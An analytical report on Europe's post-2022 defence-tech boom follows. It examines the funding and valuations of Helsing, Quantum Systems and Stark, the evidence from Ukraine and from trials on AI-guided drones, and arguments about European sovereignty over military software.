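# Europe's defence-tech boom since 2022 and the case for military AI

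## The companies and investors behind the boom

Defence-tech companies are startups, usually backed by venture capital, that build military products around software, often before any state has ordered them. In Europe this was a marginal business until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The three best-known companies are German: Helsing and Quantum Systems, from the Munich area, and Stark, from Berlin. They make drones and the software that runs them, and since the invasion they have won army contracts and reached valuations in the billions. Their founders and backers defend the work by arguing that AI makes weapons more effective, that Europe must own the technology, and that democracies can keep it under human control.

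In the traditional arms industry, a ministry writes a specification, a large group such as Rheinmetall, Thales or Leonardo develops the tank or radar to meet it, and the programme can run for decades. *German drone maker Quantum Systems secures $1.2 billion funding* (Rugamer and Ersen) gives the planned Franco-German fighter and tank programmes as examples, and contrasts them with the demand for quickly deployable drones that has driven the newcomers' growth. The industry calls the established groups "primes", short for prime contractors, and the more ambitious startups "neo-primes". A startup instead spends its investors' money first, builds what it thinks armies will want, and then looks for a buyer. If it finds none, the investors bear most of the loss.

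Much of the boom concerns the loitering munition, a drone carrying a warhead that can wait over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. Journalists also call it a one-way attack drone or kamikaze drone. It is vulnerable to jamming, which blocks the radio or satellite signals it needs for control and navigation. One way to counter jamming is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen, even if the radio link is lost. An autonomous weapon system goes further because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. Companies usually promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. All these systems can use the same airframe, in which case they differ in what the software is allowed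 to do.

### Why investors stayed away, and what changed

Venture funds' agreements with the people whose money they invest often prohibit certain investments, and weapons were commonly among them. Some investors had ethical objections of their own, and others feared for their reputation. When Spotify founder Daniel Ek backed Helsing in 2021, musicians called for a boycott of Spotify.

The commercial case was weak too. European states had cut their armies after the Cold War, and a weapons startup can sell only to governments. Its investors also eventually need a buyer for the company or a stock market listing. An investor quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026) said that "in defence tech there are only a small number of strategic acquirers". Selling or listing a company is still difficult, and only one of the ten largest sales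 and listings of defence startups to date involved a European company, the London encryption firm Arqit, which went public in 2021.

European governments began to rearm after February 2022, and the prospect of orders made defence more attractive to investors. NATO's members later pledged to spend 5% of their gross domestic product on defence and security. Defence's share of European venture capital rose from about 1% before 2020 to 4% by September 2025, according to Resilience Media's *European defence tech funding surges* (2025). Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) put the share at 11.1% a year later. Firms new to the sector also entered, including Blackstone, which manages more than $1.3 trillion, mostly in property, credit and buyouts.

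Some investors' objections to lethal weapons lasted longer than those figures suggest. In 2024, restrictions on some of Quantum Systems' investors still barred the company from making strike drones, so its founder, Florian Seibel, co-founded a separate firm, Stark, to make them, according to The Next Web's *Quantum Systems raises $1.2bn and doubles its valuation to $8bn* (2026). Quantum was not free of the restriction until July 2026. Großwald's *Quantum Systems Raises USD 1.2 Billion at an USD 8 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Seibel told the Financial Times the company had used its latest funding round to "clean up" its list of shareholders, and that those uneasy with lethal systems "had a chance here to exit". Part of the change in attitude therefore came from investors who objected selling their shares to others who did not.

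### Helsing

Helsing was founded in March 2021, eleven months before the invasion, and Quantum Systems in 2015. The war brought them money and customers. Stark is a product of the war, though the other two are commonly described that way as well.

Helsing has three founders. Torsten Reil, a computational biologist by training, had started NaturalMotion, a games company that Zynga bought. Gundbert Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer, merged his own deep-learning firm into Helsing. Reil has cited Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea as part of the motive for starting Helsing.

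At first Helsing sold only software. According to Tech.eu's *European defencetech leader Helsing secures $1.8B Series E at $18B valuation*, its software combines data from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into a single live picture that commanders can use to detect threats and track targets. Helsing planned to put such software into other firms' weapons. It signed partnerships with Rheinmetall in September 2022 and with the Swedish aircraft maker Saab a year later, and its software went into the radar of Saab's Gripen fighter. The Rheinmetall partnership fell through in 2024.

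By then Helsing was moving into hardware. Scherf's explanation is that customers wanted AI in the field more quickly (Coulter, 2026, *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed*). That is plausible, since a company that sells only software has to wait until somebody else's aircraft or missile comes up for an upgrade. Making hardware also suits a company that needs to grow, because armies buy drones by the thousand and use them up.

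Ukrainian manufacturers assemble Helsing's first loitering munition, the HF-1, a cheap model with a plywood fuselage. The HX-2, which Helsing announced in December 2024 and builds in southern Germany, has four wings in an X, a top speed of 250 km/h and a range of up to 100 km. Both navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored map data. Another program, Altra, links the HX-2 with reconnaissance drones and artillery by gathering their reports in a ground station and sending back target information. In early 2025, while 4,000 German-funded HF-1s were on their way to Ukraine, Helsing agreed to supply 6,000 HX-2s as well.

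Helsing then moved into larger machines. In June 2025 it agreed to buy Grob Aircraft, a German maker of light aircraft, and in September it unveiled the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet under development at Grob's factory. The jet is about 11 metres long and weighs about four tonnes, and an AI pilot called Centaur is meant to fly it, alone or in a group. SiliconANGLE's *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation* (2026) calls it the company's flagship product. Helsing aims to fly the jet for the first time in 2027 and bring it into service in 2029, so investors who bought in during the summer of 2026 were paying partly for an aircraft that had not yet flown.

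Helsing also makes the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider that listens for ships and submarines for up to 90 days at a time. The company set up a factory for it in Plymouth, but the factory closed after the Royal Navy chose a rival, Ocean Infinity, for its Atlantic sensor network.

### Quantum Systems and Stark

Seibel, a former helicopter pilot in the German armed forces, founded Quantum Systems in 2015. For most of its first decade, the company sold drones to industries such as agriculture, according to Resilience Media. Its drones take off vertically and then fly on wings, so they can survey crops or look for artillery without needing a runway. After the invasion of Ukraine they were used for reconnaissance, and the company says they flew more than 19,000 missions there in 2025. Its MOSAIC UXS program connects drones, sensors and counter-drone equipment in one network.

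Unlike most startups of its kind, Quantum says it makes a profit. Its revenue doubled to about €300 million in 2025, and Großwald puts the target for 2026 near €700 million.

Quantum has widened its product range fast. It is now involved in interceptors, which are drones that destroy other drones in flight. Robotics Press describes a German-funded project in which the company adds rocket boosters and AI to a Ukrainian design, the STRILA-2, for Ukraine's National Guard, with 15,000 units envisaged. Quantum has also bought Fernride, a specialist in driverless ground vehicles. In September 2026 it showed its first surface and underwater vessels, according to *Seavex und Subvex* (2026) from the German defence news site hartpunkt. The remaining step is to weapons that strike ground targets. After the July round, Seibel named deep-strike missiles as an option. Hartpunkt's *Quantum Systems prüft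 Engagement in den Bereichen Strike und Space* (2026) reported that by 20 October the company was examining both strike and space, and weighing takeovers that would help it become a prime contractor.

Stark, a Berlin company, has made strike drones from the start, and its main product is the Virtus loitering munition. It won its first contract within nine months of its founding and now works in five countries. Seibel has said of a merger, "If it makes sense, we'll do it", but a Stark spokesperson said there were no plans for one.

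### The money

In the three companies' funding rounds, a valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, though nobody has paid that sum for the whole company.

| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | Nov 2021 | €100m | – | Prima Materia (Daniel Ek) |
| Helsing | Sept 2023 | €209m | – | General Catalyst |
| Helsing | July 2024 | €450m | about €5bn | General Catalyst |
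| Helsing | June 2025 | €600m | €12bn | Prima Materia |
| Helsing | July 2026 | $1.8bn | $18bn | Dragoneer, Lightspeed and others |
| Quantum Systems | late 2023 | €63.6m | – | – |
| Quantum Systems | May 2025 | €160m | – | – |
| Quantum Systems | Nov 2025 | €180m | above €3bn | Balderton |
| Quantum Systems | July 2026 | $1.2bn | about $8bn | Blackstone, Noteus, Airbus, Advent |
| Stark | 2025 | $62m | $500m | Sequoia |
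| Stark | June 2026 | €500m | above €3.5bn | Sequoia, Founders Fund |

The funding rounds of summer 2026 were far larger than those before them. Quantum raised more in one round than in the eleven years since its founding, according to aero.de's *Quantum Systems* (2026), and Helsing's $1.8 billion exceeds the roughly €1.37 billion it had raised before. Helsing (2026) said that investors had wanted considerably more shares than it was offering. The Next Web's *Stark Defence raises €500M led by Sequoia and Founders Fund* reports that Stark's value roughly tripled within months.

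Investors at these valuations are counting on a great deal of growth. At roughly €7 billion, Quantum is valued at about 23 times its 2025 revenue, or ten times the revenue it hopes for in 2026. An analyst cited in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) said in January that the startups would now have to prove they could turn funding into production at scale. Stark is putting more than 80% of its June round into research and manufacturing and aims to make thousands of systems a month, according to the NATO Innovation Fund (2026), which took part in the round.

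The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture investor funded by 24 of NATO's 32 members, so taxpayers carry some of the risk that a startup fails. It started in 2023 with a little over €1 billion. It buys shares in young companies working on defence, security and what it calls resilience, and invests in other venture funds. Stark is one of its more directly military holdings. The fund has also backed Isar Aerospace, a German company that builds rockets for small satellites. In July 2026 it joined a $40 million round for Greenjets, a propulsion company that the British defence ministry had picked to develop a low-cost drone interceptor (NATO Innovation Fund, 2026). Another of its investments is in same-day diagnosis of infections.

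Private funds that specialise in defence have also multiplied. Resilience Media counted eight from before 2022, then six new ones in 2023, ten in 2024 and five more by September 2025. The Dutch firm Keen raised €125 million for one. Expeditions Fund II, backed by the NATO fund, has €197 million and looks for early-stage defence founders. These sums are small compared with the rounds in the table. Specialist funds mostly make early investments, and companies that need several hundred million turn to large general investors, many of them American.

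### How large the boom is

European startups in defence, security and resilience raised a record $8.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, 55% more than in 2024, according to *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026), by the startup tracker Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund. Of that money, 44% went to AI. The total was 13% of all European venture capital. Officials and investors quote the $8.7 billion figure more often than any other.

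The category "defence, security and resilience" covers much more than weapons. It includes quantum computers, AI chips, nuclear fusion, batteries, protein sequencing and the recycling of critical minerals, on the reasoning that an alliance under threat needs all of these. The largest sum on the 2025 list, $800 million, went to a quantum computing company in Cambridge. Helsing received the second largest, and a London company that uses AI to discover drugs was close behind.

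Dealroom's narrower count, which includes only startups whose business is defence, gives $2.6 billion for the same year, less than a third of the headline $8.7 billion. AI's 44% share of the headline total is about $3.8 billion. That is more than all the startups in the narrower count raised, so much of that money cannot have gone into military AI. Resilience Media gives $929 million for AI-focused defence startups by September 2025, most of it raised by Helsing. Growth was also uneven, as rounds above $100 million brought in 154% more than the year before, while funding for early and middle-stage companies fell by 10% and 13% respectively.

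Even on the narrow count, funding has risen steeply since then. European defence startups had raised $7.4 billion in 2026 by 20 September, with nearly half going to Helsing, Quantum and Stark. Dealroom expected the total to reach $10.5 billion by the end of the year, according to Ruitenberg (2026) in *European defense startups to raise record $10.5 billion in 2026, Dealroom forecasts*. Uforce raised $700 million in November, according to Tech.eu's *Defencetech UFORCE raises $700M, EIC Scaling Club companies raise €4B* (2026). The company is building a defence group by buying smaller firms, and Resilience Media puts its valuation at $6 billion.

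The United States remains far ahead. American startups had raised $19.6 billion by the same point in 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' account of the Dealroom data, or about 75% of all defence venture funding in NATO and allied countries. That is the lowest American share on record, down from an average of 85% between 2019 and 2025, even though American funding grew. But Anduril alone, an American maker of autonomous weapons and the software to direct them, raised $5 billion in May 2026. That is almost twice what all European defence startups together raised in 2025, and well above the combined total for Helsing, Quantum and Stark in their record summer.

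## Does AI make weapons more effective? Evidence from Ukraine and from trials

Most small strike drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link. The pilot watches video from the drone's nose camera and steers by hand until impact, so soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. Jamming cuts the link, and many drones never arrive. The military case for adding AI is that software that recognises the target in the camera picture can finish the approach without the link. The drone then needs its pilot for only part of the flight, so one person can handle more drones. If cheap drones hit reliably and need few people, the argument goes, a small army can destroy a large one's vehicles and supplies faster than it can replace them, which should deter the large army from attacking.

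Few dispute that jamming stops many drones. A briefing to the British parliament, cited by Defence24, noted reports blaming it for 75% of Ukraine's drone losses. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which Kateryna Bondar wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. It explains that Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone's link to its pilot often fails just before impact. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can delay the picture by two or three seconds, in which time a truck at 50 km/h moves about 30 to 40 metres.

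AI is one of several ways to counter jamming. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag. Other drones switch between radio frequencies.

### What the software does

"AI drone" can refer to any of four functions, and they are at very different stages.

Navigation keeps a drone on its route without satellite signals. Ukraine's long-range drones use it to follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints around Russian air defences. One of these drones, the Lyutyi, has reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, but an operator still flies most of its final approach by hand.

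Target recognition software marks objects in the picture and labels them, for example as a tank or a truck. CSIS reports that its range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. Decoys, camouflage and fog still cause errors, and developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its disguises.

The VGI-9 is a widely used Ukrainian terminal guidance system. The pilot finds the target on screen, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock, and the drone then descends on its own. If the pilot locks on before the drone enters a jammer's radius, losing the radio link afterwards matters little. When the target is a tank, the drone will probably hit it, though not necessarily where the armour is thin.

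In 2025 CSIS found that people in Ukraine still chose what to attack, and that drones did not usually find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. A Ukrainian pilot interviewed for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) said that Helsing's HX-2 drone can identify a target independently and flies on alone once the pilot has confirmed the target. The drone cannot yet tell whether a target has already been destroyed.

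Software can defeat jamming through navigation and terminal guidance without choosing the target. Evidence that this guidance works therefore does not support letting machines select whom to attack.

### How much guidance adds

In the best-known figures, from CSIS, missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%. With what CSIS calls autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, the rate rises from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. Units then often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

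The study describes the improvement as three to four times, but a rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold. For a skilled pilot, the gain is between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell guidance modules. The study does not give the number of flights the figures are based on or compare the same drone with guidance on and off. Experience was also limited, since the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

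Accounts also conflict on moving targets. CSIS describes the VGI-9 as able to hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones cannot yet hit moving trucks. Guidance plausibly helps, because how it gets round a jammer is well understood, but the fivefold gain is much less certain.

Whether guidance is worth buying depends on its price. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit probability. A guided drone is the better buy if guidance raises its price by a smaller factor than its hit rate. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, the guided drone must cost less than five times as much as the unguided one.

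The table uses prices of $500 for a drone and $100 for a guidance module. The module price is the top of the $50 to $100 range that CSIS gives for a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The drone price and hit rates are illustrative, although the hit rates in the first two rows fall within the CSIS ranges.

| Case | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Cost per hit, $500 drone | Cost per hit, $600 guided drone | Guidance pays below a drone price of |
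|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15% | 75% | $3,333 | $800 | $2,500 |
| Skilled pilot | 40% | 75% | $1,250 | $800 | $938 |
| Average pilot, weaker guidance | 15% | 36% | $3,333 | $1,667 | $1,200 |

At these prices, a cheap module is good value in every row of the table. An expensive module is harder to justify, especially for a unit with good pilots.

This cost calculation leaves out some things that matter to an army. Trained operators are scarce, and every extra launch exposes a crew to attack, so guidance that reduces the number of launches may be worth more than the money it saves. A larger warhead may destroy a tank that a small one only damages. Distance or jamming also puts some targets out of the cheap drone's reach, however little it costs.

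### One operator, many drones

Autonomous guidance already makes it easier to find drone pilots, though it does not let one pilot fly ten drones at once. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces successfully attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, so the attack is not evidence that AI reduces the number of operators needed. Swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves, were still limited to small experiments when CSIS published its study. Germany has since run an exercise with Stark's Virtus and Quantum Systems' Vector reconnaissance drone that aimed to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. According to Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with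 STARK loitering munitions*, Germany's armed forces want a capability they can scale up by 2027.

The deterrence argument depends on enough cheap drones getting through. Russia launched 7,947 Lancet and Molniya strike drones between 29 October and 4 November 2026, and Ukraine stopped 7,225 of them, almost 91%, according to Ukrainian general staff figures in hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). The other 722, about one in eleven, got through, or about a hundred a day.

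Terminal guidance does not help a drone that the defender shoots down first. Large numbers of drones can still wear out a defender, but the attacker pays for the ones it loses, and a potential aggressor can build cheap drones too. Hit rates cannot show whether a stock of such drones would deter Russia from attacking a NATO country, because that is a judgement about Russian decisions.

AI also helps detect incoming weapons, and this benefit is less disputed. Ukraine's Zvook network listens for low-flying drones and missiles with stations that cost about $500 each, and its software classifies the sounds. According to CSIS, a detection typically reaches the military's shared digital map within 12 seconds, and the false alarm rate is 1.6%. Ukraine can therefore keep many radars off, and hidden, until a target is detected.

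### Brave1 and feedback from the front

Supporters of the new companies also argue that software lets a weapon improve during a war. Zvook's developers need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, and can then update every station remotely. Russian jamming defeated the American company Skydio's older X2 drone in 2022. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor that changes frequencies and can navigate without GPS.

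Ukraine has built an institution around this kind of feedback. The Ministry of Digital Transformation set up Brave1 in April 2023 with the defence ministry, the general staff and other state bodies, as a single point of contact for defence startups. A team with a promising design can apply for a grant, get an assessment from military experts, and test the product on a range or with a combat unit. Brave1 also helps with the paperwork required before the army can buy a product, but it does not manufacture weapons itself.

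Since 2025 Ukraine has run an online marketplace, Brave1 Market, where military units can compare and order products. Units earn points for strikes that they can confirm on video, and can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Manufacturers therefore find out quickly what soldiers want, without waiting for a ministry to write a specification. But the points favour results that show up well on camera.

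Ukraine can offer companies battlefield data that is hard to get elsewhere. The defence ministry was already letting vetted companies train software on its labelled drone footage inside a protected system, without taking the footage away, when Brave1 announced a similar service in early 2026. The new service, Dataroom, was built with the American software company Palantir and is aimed first at detecting and intercepting drones in the air. Through another programme, Test in Ukraine, which opened in July 2025, foreign firms can send a product and train Ukrainian users, who try it out and report back.

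### Helsing's drones in Ukraine

The HF-1, Helsing's plywood drone, drew early complaints about its price and software. In April 2025 Bloomberg quoted a Ukrainian soldier, Oleksandr Karpiuk, who said it cost €16,700 and a similar drone no more than €2,200. Other soldiers said that cheaper drones had better software. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, Helsing denied that the price was so high and said it met standards set by the German and Ukrainian defence ministries. It also said that front-line drones with its software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost. Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, told Bloomberg that Helsing's Altra software had problems but worked really well, hitting targets up to 75 km away, and that the company updated it weekly.

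If Karpiuk's prices were right, the HF-1 cost 7.6 times as much as the cheaper drone. Even if the HF-1 hit its target 75% of the time and the cheaper drone only 15%, each hit would cost about €22,300 with the HF-1 and €14,700 with the cheaper drone. Helsing would have to justify the difference by the HF-1's range, or by targets that the cheaper drone could not reach.

Helsing had delivered 1,950 HF-1s by July 2025, and Ukrainian forces had used several hundred of them in combat, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025). That November, about 40% of the drones shipped were still in Ukrainian storage, according to a German defence ministry presentation seen by Bloomberg and reported by Kyiv Post. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant and apparently the same man who had complained about the price, told DW in 2026 that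 the HF-1 had done poorly at first but that Helsing had listened to feedback. He said it had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine.

The HX-2 also started badly. Bloomberg's sources said it had trouble taking off and lacked some of the AI components meant to control it, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). In one Ukrainian unit's front-line tests, only 25% of the drones launched, and three sources blamed the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. A Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry recorded hits in five of 14 missions, or 36%. Technical faults, including unstable video and limited ability to acquire targets, caused most of the failures, according to a Politico article reprinted as ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026).

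In its reply, Helsing (2026) denied that Ukraine was holding off on orders. It said that more than six units had asked for the HX-2, that the unit which tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that the drone had scored at or near 100% in military trials elsewhere. The company also told Politico that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for any assessment to be reliable.

Helsing is right that the sample is small. By a standard statistical estimate, five hits in 14 missions are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%, which is still far below 100%. The result also depends on the whole weapon, including its catapult and radio, so it is little guide to how well the onboard vision works when the other parts work.

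Reports since then have been more favourable but inconclusive. When DW visited a crew near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a motor failed to start and the crew then abandoned the flight because of cloud, but the crew hit a truck on its next deployment. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade told Ukrainian state media that about 80% of launched HX-2s hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Because that rate covers only launched drones, it excludes any that fail on the catapult.

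Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reported that by October demand for the HX-2 was growing among Ukrainian units. According to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход*, this was partly because a speed limit on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, led soldiers to look for drones with another secure link. In the same article, 24 Канал questions whether Helsing can make enough HX-2s.

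### Trials outside Ukraine

Helsing's most ambitious software is Centaur, the AI pilot intended for its future combat jet. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab and Helsing flew it three times in a Gripen E fighter with a human pilot on board for safety. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft through simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. On the last flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The flights were evidence that the software could control a real fighter, but three supervised flights cannot establish that it fights better than a person.

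Stark launched two Virtus drones at Haraka Storm, a British army exercise in Kenya that October, and both missed, one of them by some accounts with its battery on fire. Its drones also missed in a German trial, making four misses in four attempts, according to The Spectator Australia. Helsing hit five targets in the British trial and 17 in the German one, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*.

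Stark said that the trials were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. It also said it had "crashed a hundred times" during development. In Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, several people in the industry, including competitors, defended Stark, arguing that a company whose prototypes never fail is not pushing hard enough. Nicholas Nelson, an investor at Archangel, thought defence should be much less forgiving. Both views are reasonable, but while a prototype's miss may help its engineers, it is not evidence that the weapon works.

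The HX-2 did much better at a US Army exercise in Lithuania in 2026, where 17 drones scored 15 hits and two near misses, according to an Axios report relayed by UNITED24 Media. The exercise included heavy jamming of the kind Russia uses. InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026) reports that the jamming stopped an American reconnaissance drone from working properly, so soldiers also used the HX-2 to search for and track targets. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* quotes Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, crediting the drone's onboard vision.

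Helsing's drone hit its target on 5 of 14 flights in the war and later on 15 of 17 in an exercise. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Helsing had months to fix the drone in between, but an exercise is also easier than a war, and the published numbers are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

Germany tested the Virtus and HX-2 attack drones with live warheads at Meppen, the Bundeswehr's weapons test centre. The tests checked whether the drones reliably hit designated targets and whether the warheads worked on impact. Both drones passed, but the procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). Neither drone has completed its full qualification.

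The Virtus passed its trial at the end of August and the HX-2 passed in November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The same site had already reported a first successful live-fire campaign on 8 September, which rules out November for the Virtus. Höller places both trials in the week of 9 November, probably because the procurement office's announcement, reproduced in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), gives that week without distinguishing between the drones.

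The Bundeswehr seems to expect its loitering munitions to hit less often in war than in trials. General Carsten Breuer, its most senior officer, said in December 2025 that German-made models had a hit probability above 90% in recent tests, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. For combat, the army apparently assumes at least 25%, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). At 25%, it would need an average of four drones per hit. Germany's planned purchase of 4,350 HX-2s for €267.7 million, including simulators and other equipment, worked out at about €61,500 per drone, or €246,000 per hit, which is cheap for hitting a modern tank but expensive for hitting a truck.

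## Does Europe need its own military AI? Governments, contracts and foreign capital

Even if AI makes weapons more effective, European armies could buy it from American companies, which have far more money to develop it. The case for European suppliers rests on sovereignty, which here means a European state's ability to obtain, change and use its weapons and their software without another country's permission.

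Supporters argue that European states should fund European firms because Europe may have to fight without American help. In their view, whoever controls a weapon's software controls the weapon, so an army that buys its software abroad depends on the seller and the seller's government. Helsing, which would profit from such funding, argues in *Dedication To Mission* that open societies which care about ethics "cannot leave the development of advanced defence technologies to third parties". Daniel Ek, who co-chairs Helsing and would also profit as an investor, described his 2025 investment in the company as a commitment to "Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Intradefairs' *Helsing, a European defence tech startup, secures €600 million*.

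Nobody can tell from trials or contracts whether America would help Europe in a war, because that depends on future American politics. But a drone industry takes years to build, so even a modest chance that Europe would have to fight alone could justify starting early.

The claim about software is well founded. Target recognition needs constant retraining, so a supplier could make a weapon steadily less useful by withholding updates. Ukrainian soldiers have had a milder version of this problem with Starlink's speed limit.

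This is a weaker argument for funding European firms. The contract largely determines how dependent a buyer becomes. An army may be freer with a foreign company that hands over its code and lets the army make spare parts than with a domestic company that does neither. Nor does a European supplier make every European state sovereign. Helsing works with Germany, Estonia, Britain and Ukraine, according to Coulter. If Estonia's army relied on German-made drones, it would need Germany to approve the export of replacements. Estonia may well prefer depending on Germany to depending on the United States, but it would still depend on another country.

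People call a weapons company "sovereign" for any of four reasons: Europeans own it, it manufactures in Europe, its government customer controls the source code, or no outside power can cut off its supply of parts. A company can meet one of these tests and fail another.

### Who owns Helsing and Stark

Much of the money in Helsing's July 2026 round came from North America. The American firm Dragoneer led it, and JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Canada's public pension investor made three of the largest new investments, according to The Next Web's *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*. Helsing calls itself "predominantly European-owned" without giving a figure. In May, when the planned round was still $1.2 billion, its co-chief executive, Torsten Reil, put European ownership at about 80%. White & Case, a law firm that advised two of the investors, calls it "majority European-owned",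 which could mean any share above 50%.

The size of the round limits how much it can have diluted European ownership. At a valuation of $18 billion, $1.8 billion buys 10% of the company. If Europeans owned 80% before the round and bought none of the new shares, they would own 72% after it, or less if they also sold existing shares.

Control also depends on who sits on the board, and the funding round left Helsing's board unchanged. Ek's co-chairman is Tom Enders, the German former head of Airbus. Helsing says it has no contracts with the US government and remains under European control. On present evidence it passes the ownership test, but that could change. Venture investors eventually have to sell, and Helsing has adopted a European corporate structure that companies often choose before listing on a stock market. A listing would make its shares much easier for foreign investors to buy.

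The dispute at Stark has been about one shareholder, Peter Thiel, a German-born American billionaire who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is close to President Trump and has voiced scepticism of liberal democracy. When Stark's first large German contract came before parliament in February 2026, Dietmar Bartsch of the Left party called for a halt, objecting to paying billions to a firm sponsored by "an avowed opponent of liberal democracies", according to AFP's *German drone deal under scrutiny over Thiel stake in start-up* (2026). Sara Nanni of the Greens wanted the investors carefully vetted, but said that a country unwilling to buy high-tech equipment from America must be "prepared to take on more risk". Thomas Röwekamp, the conservative chairman of the defence committee, thought the stake mattered little when German troops in Lithuania urgently needed drones. The Social Democrat Andreas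 Schwarz noted that Thiel already had stakes in other software companies that German authorities and NATO use.

Defence Minister Boris Pistorius had also asked what influence Thiel had, but by the day of the vote he saw "absolutely no concerns", according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). The ministry was relying on Stark's own written confirmation that Thiel owned less than 10% and had no special access to technical details or insight into operational decisions.

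That account is now out of date. In June, Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, co-led a €500 million round that valued Stark at more than €3.5 billion, so the new shares made up at most a seventh of the company. The February assurance doesn't cover how much Founders Fund owned after June or what rights came with the shares. It also doesn't address Bartsch's complaint that public money would enrich Thiel, which would happen even if he never saw Stark's technical drawings.

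### Who makes the weapons and controls the code

Both companies pass the production test for the drones Germany is buying, which are made in Germany, according to Connor and Shelton (2026) in *Germany news*. Local production protects an army against a foreign export ban and makes it easier to expand output in a war, but it does not give the army any control over the software.

The best evidence that a European state can gain such power comes from a combat aircraft project. The Franco-German fighter programme collapsed in June 2026 after a long feud between Airbus and France's Dassault over who would lead it. Germany went ahead alone with the "combat cloud", the software that lets aircraft, drones and sensors share what they detect. Stan (2026) reported in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* that Berlin was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing, according to documents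 seen by Politico. In July, parliament's budget committee approved a research project of a little over €220 million. That sum also pays for two experimental uncrewed combat aircraft and two ground control stations, so Helsing's part must be smaller. The €580 million may include later phases.

By early November, Helsing had handed the German procurement office the source code of the project's core program, MissionOSBw. According to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026), which reproduces a text from the procurement office's press staff, the state holds the code and may use, change and develop it for future weapons. The program has open interfaces, so another company's radar or autonomy software can plug into it without Helsing rebuilding the whole system. hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026) reports that the Bundeswehr has begun to apply this kind of modular, open design across its arms projects.

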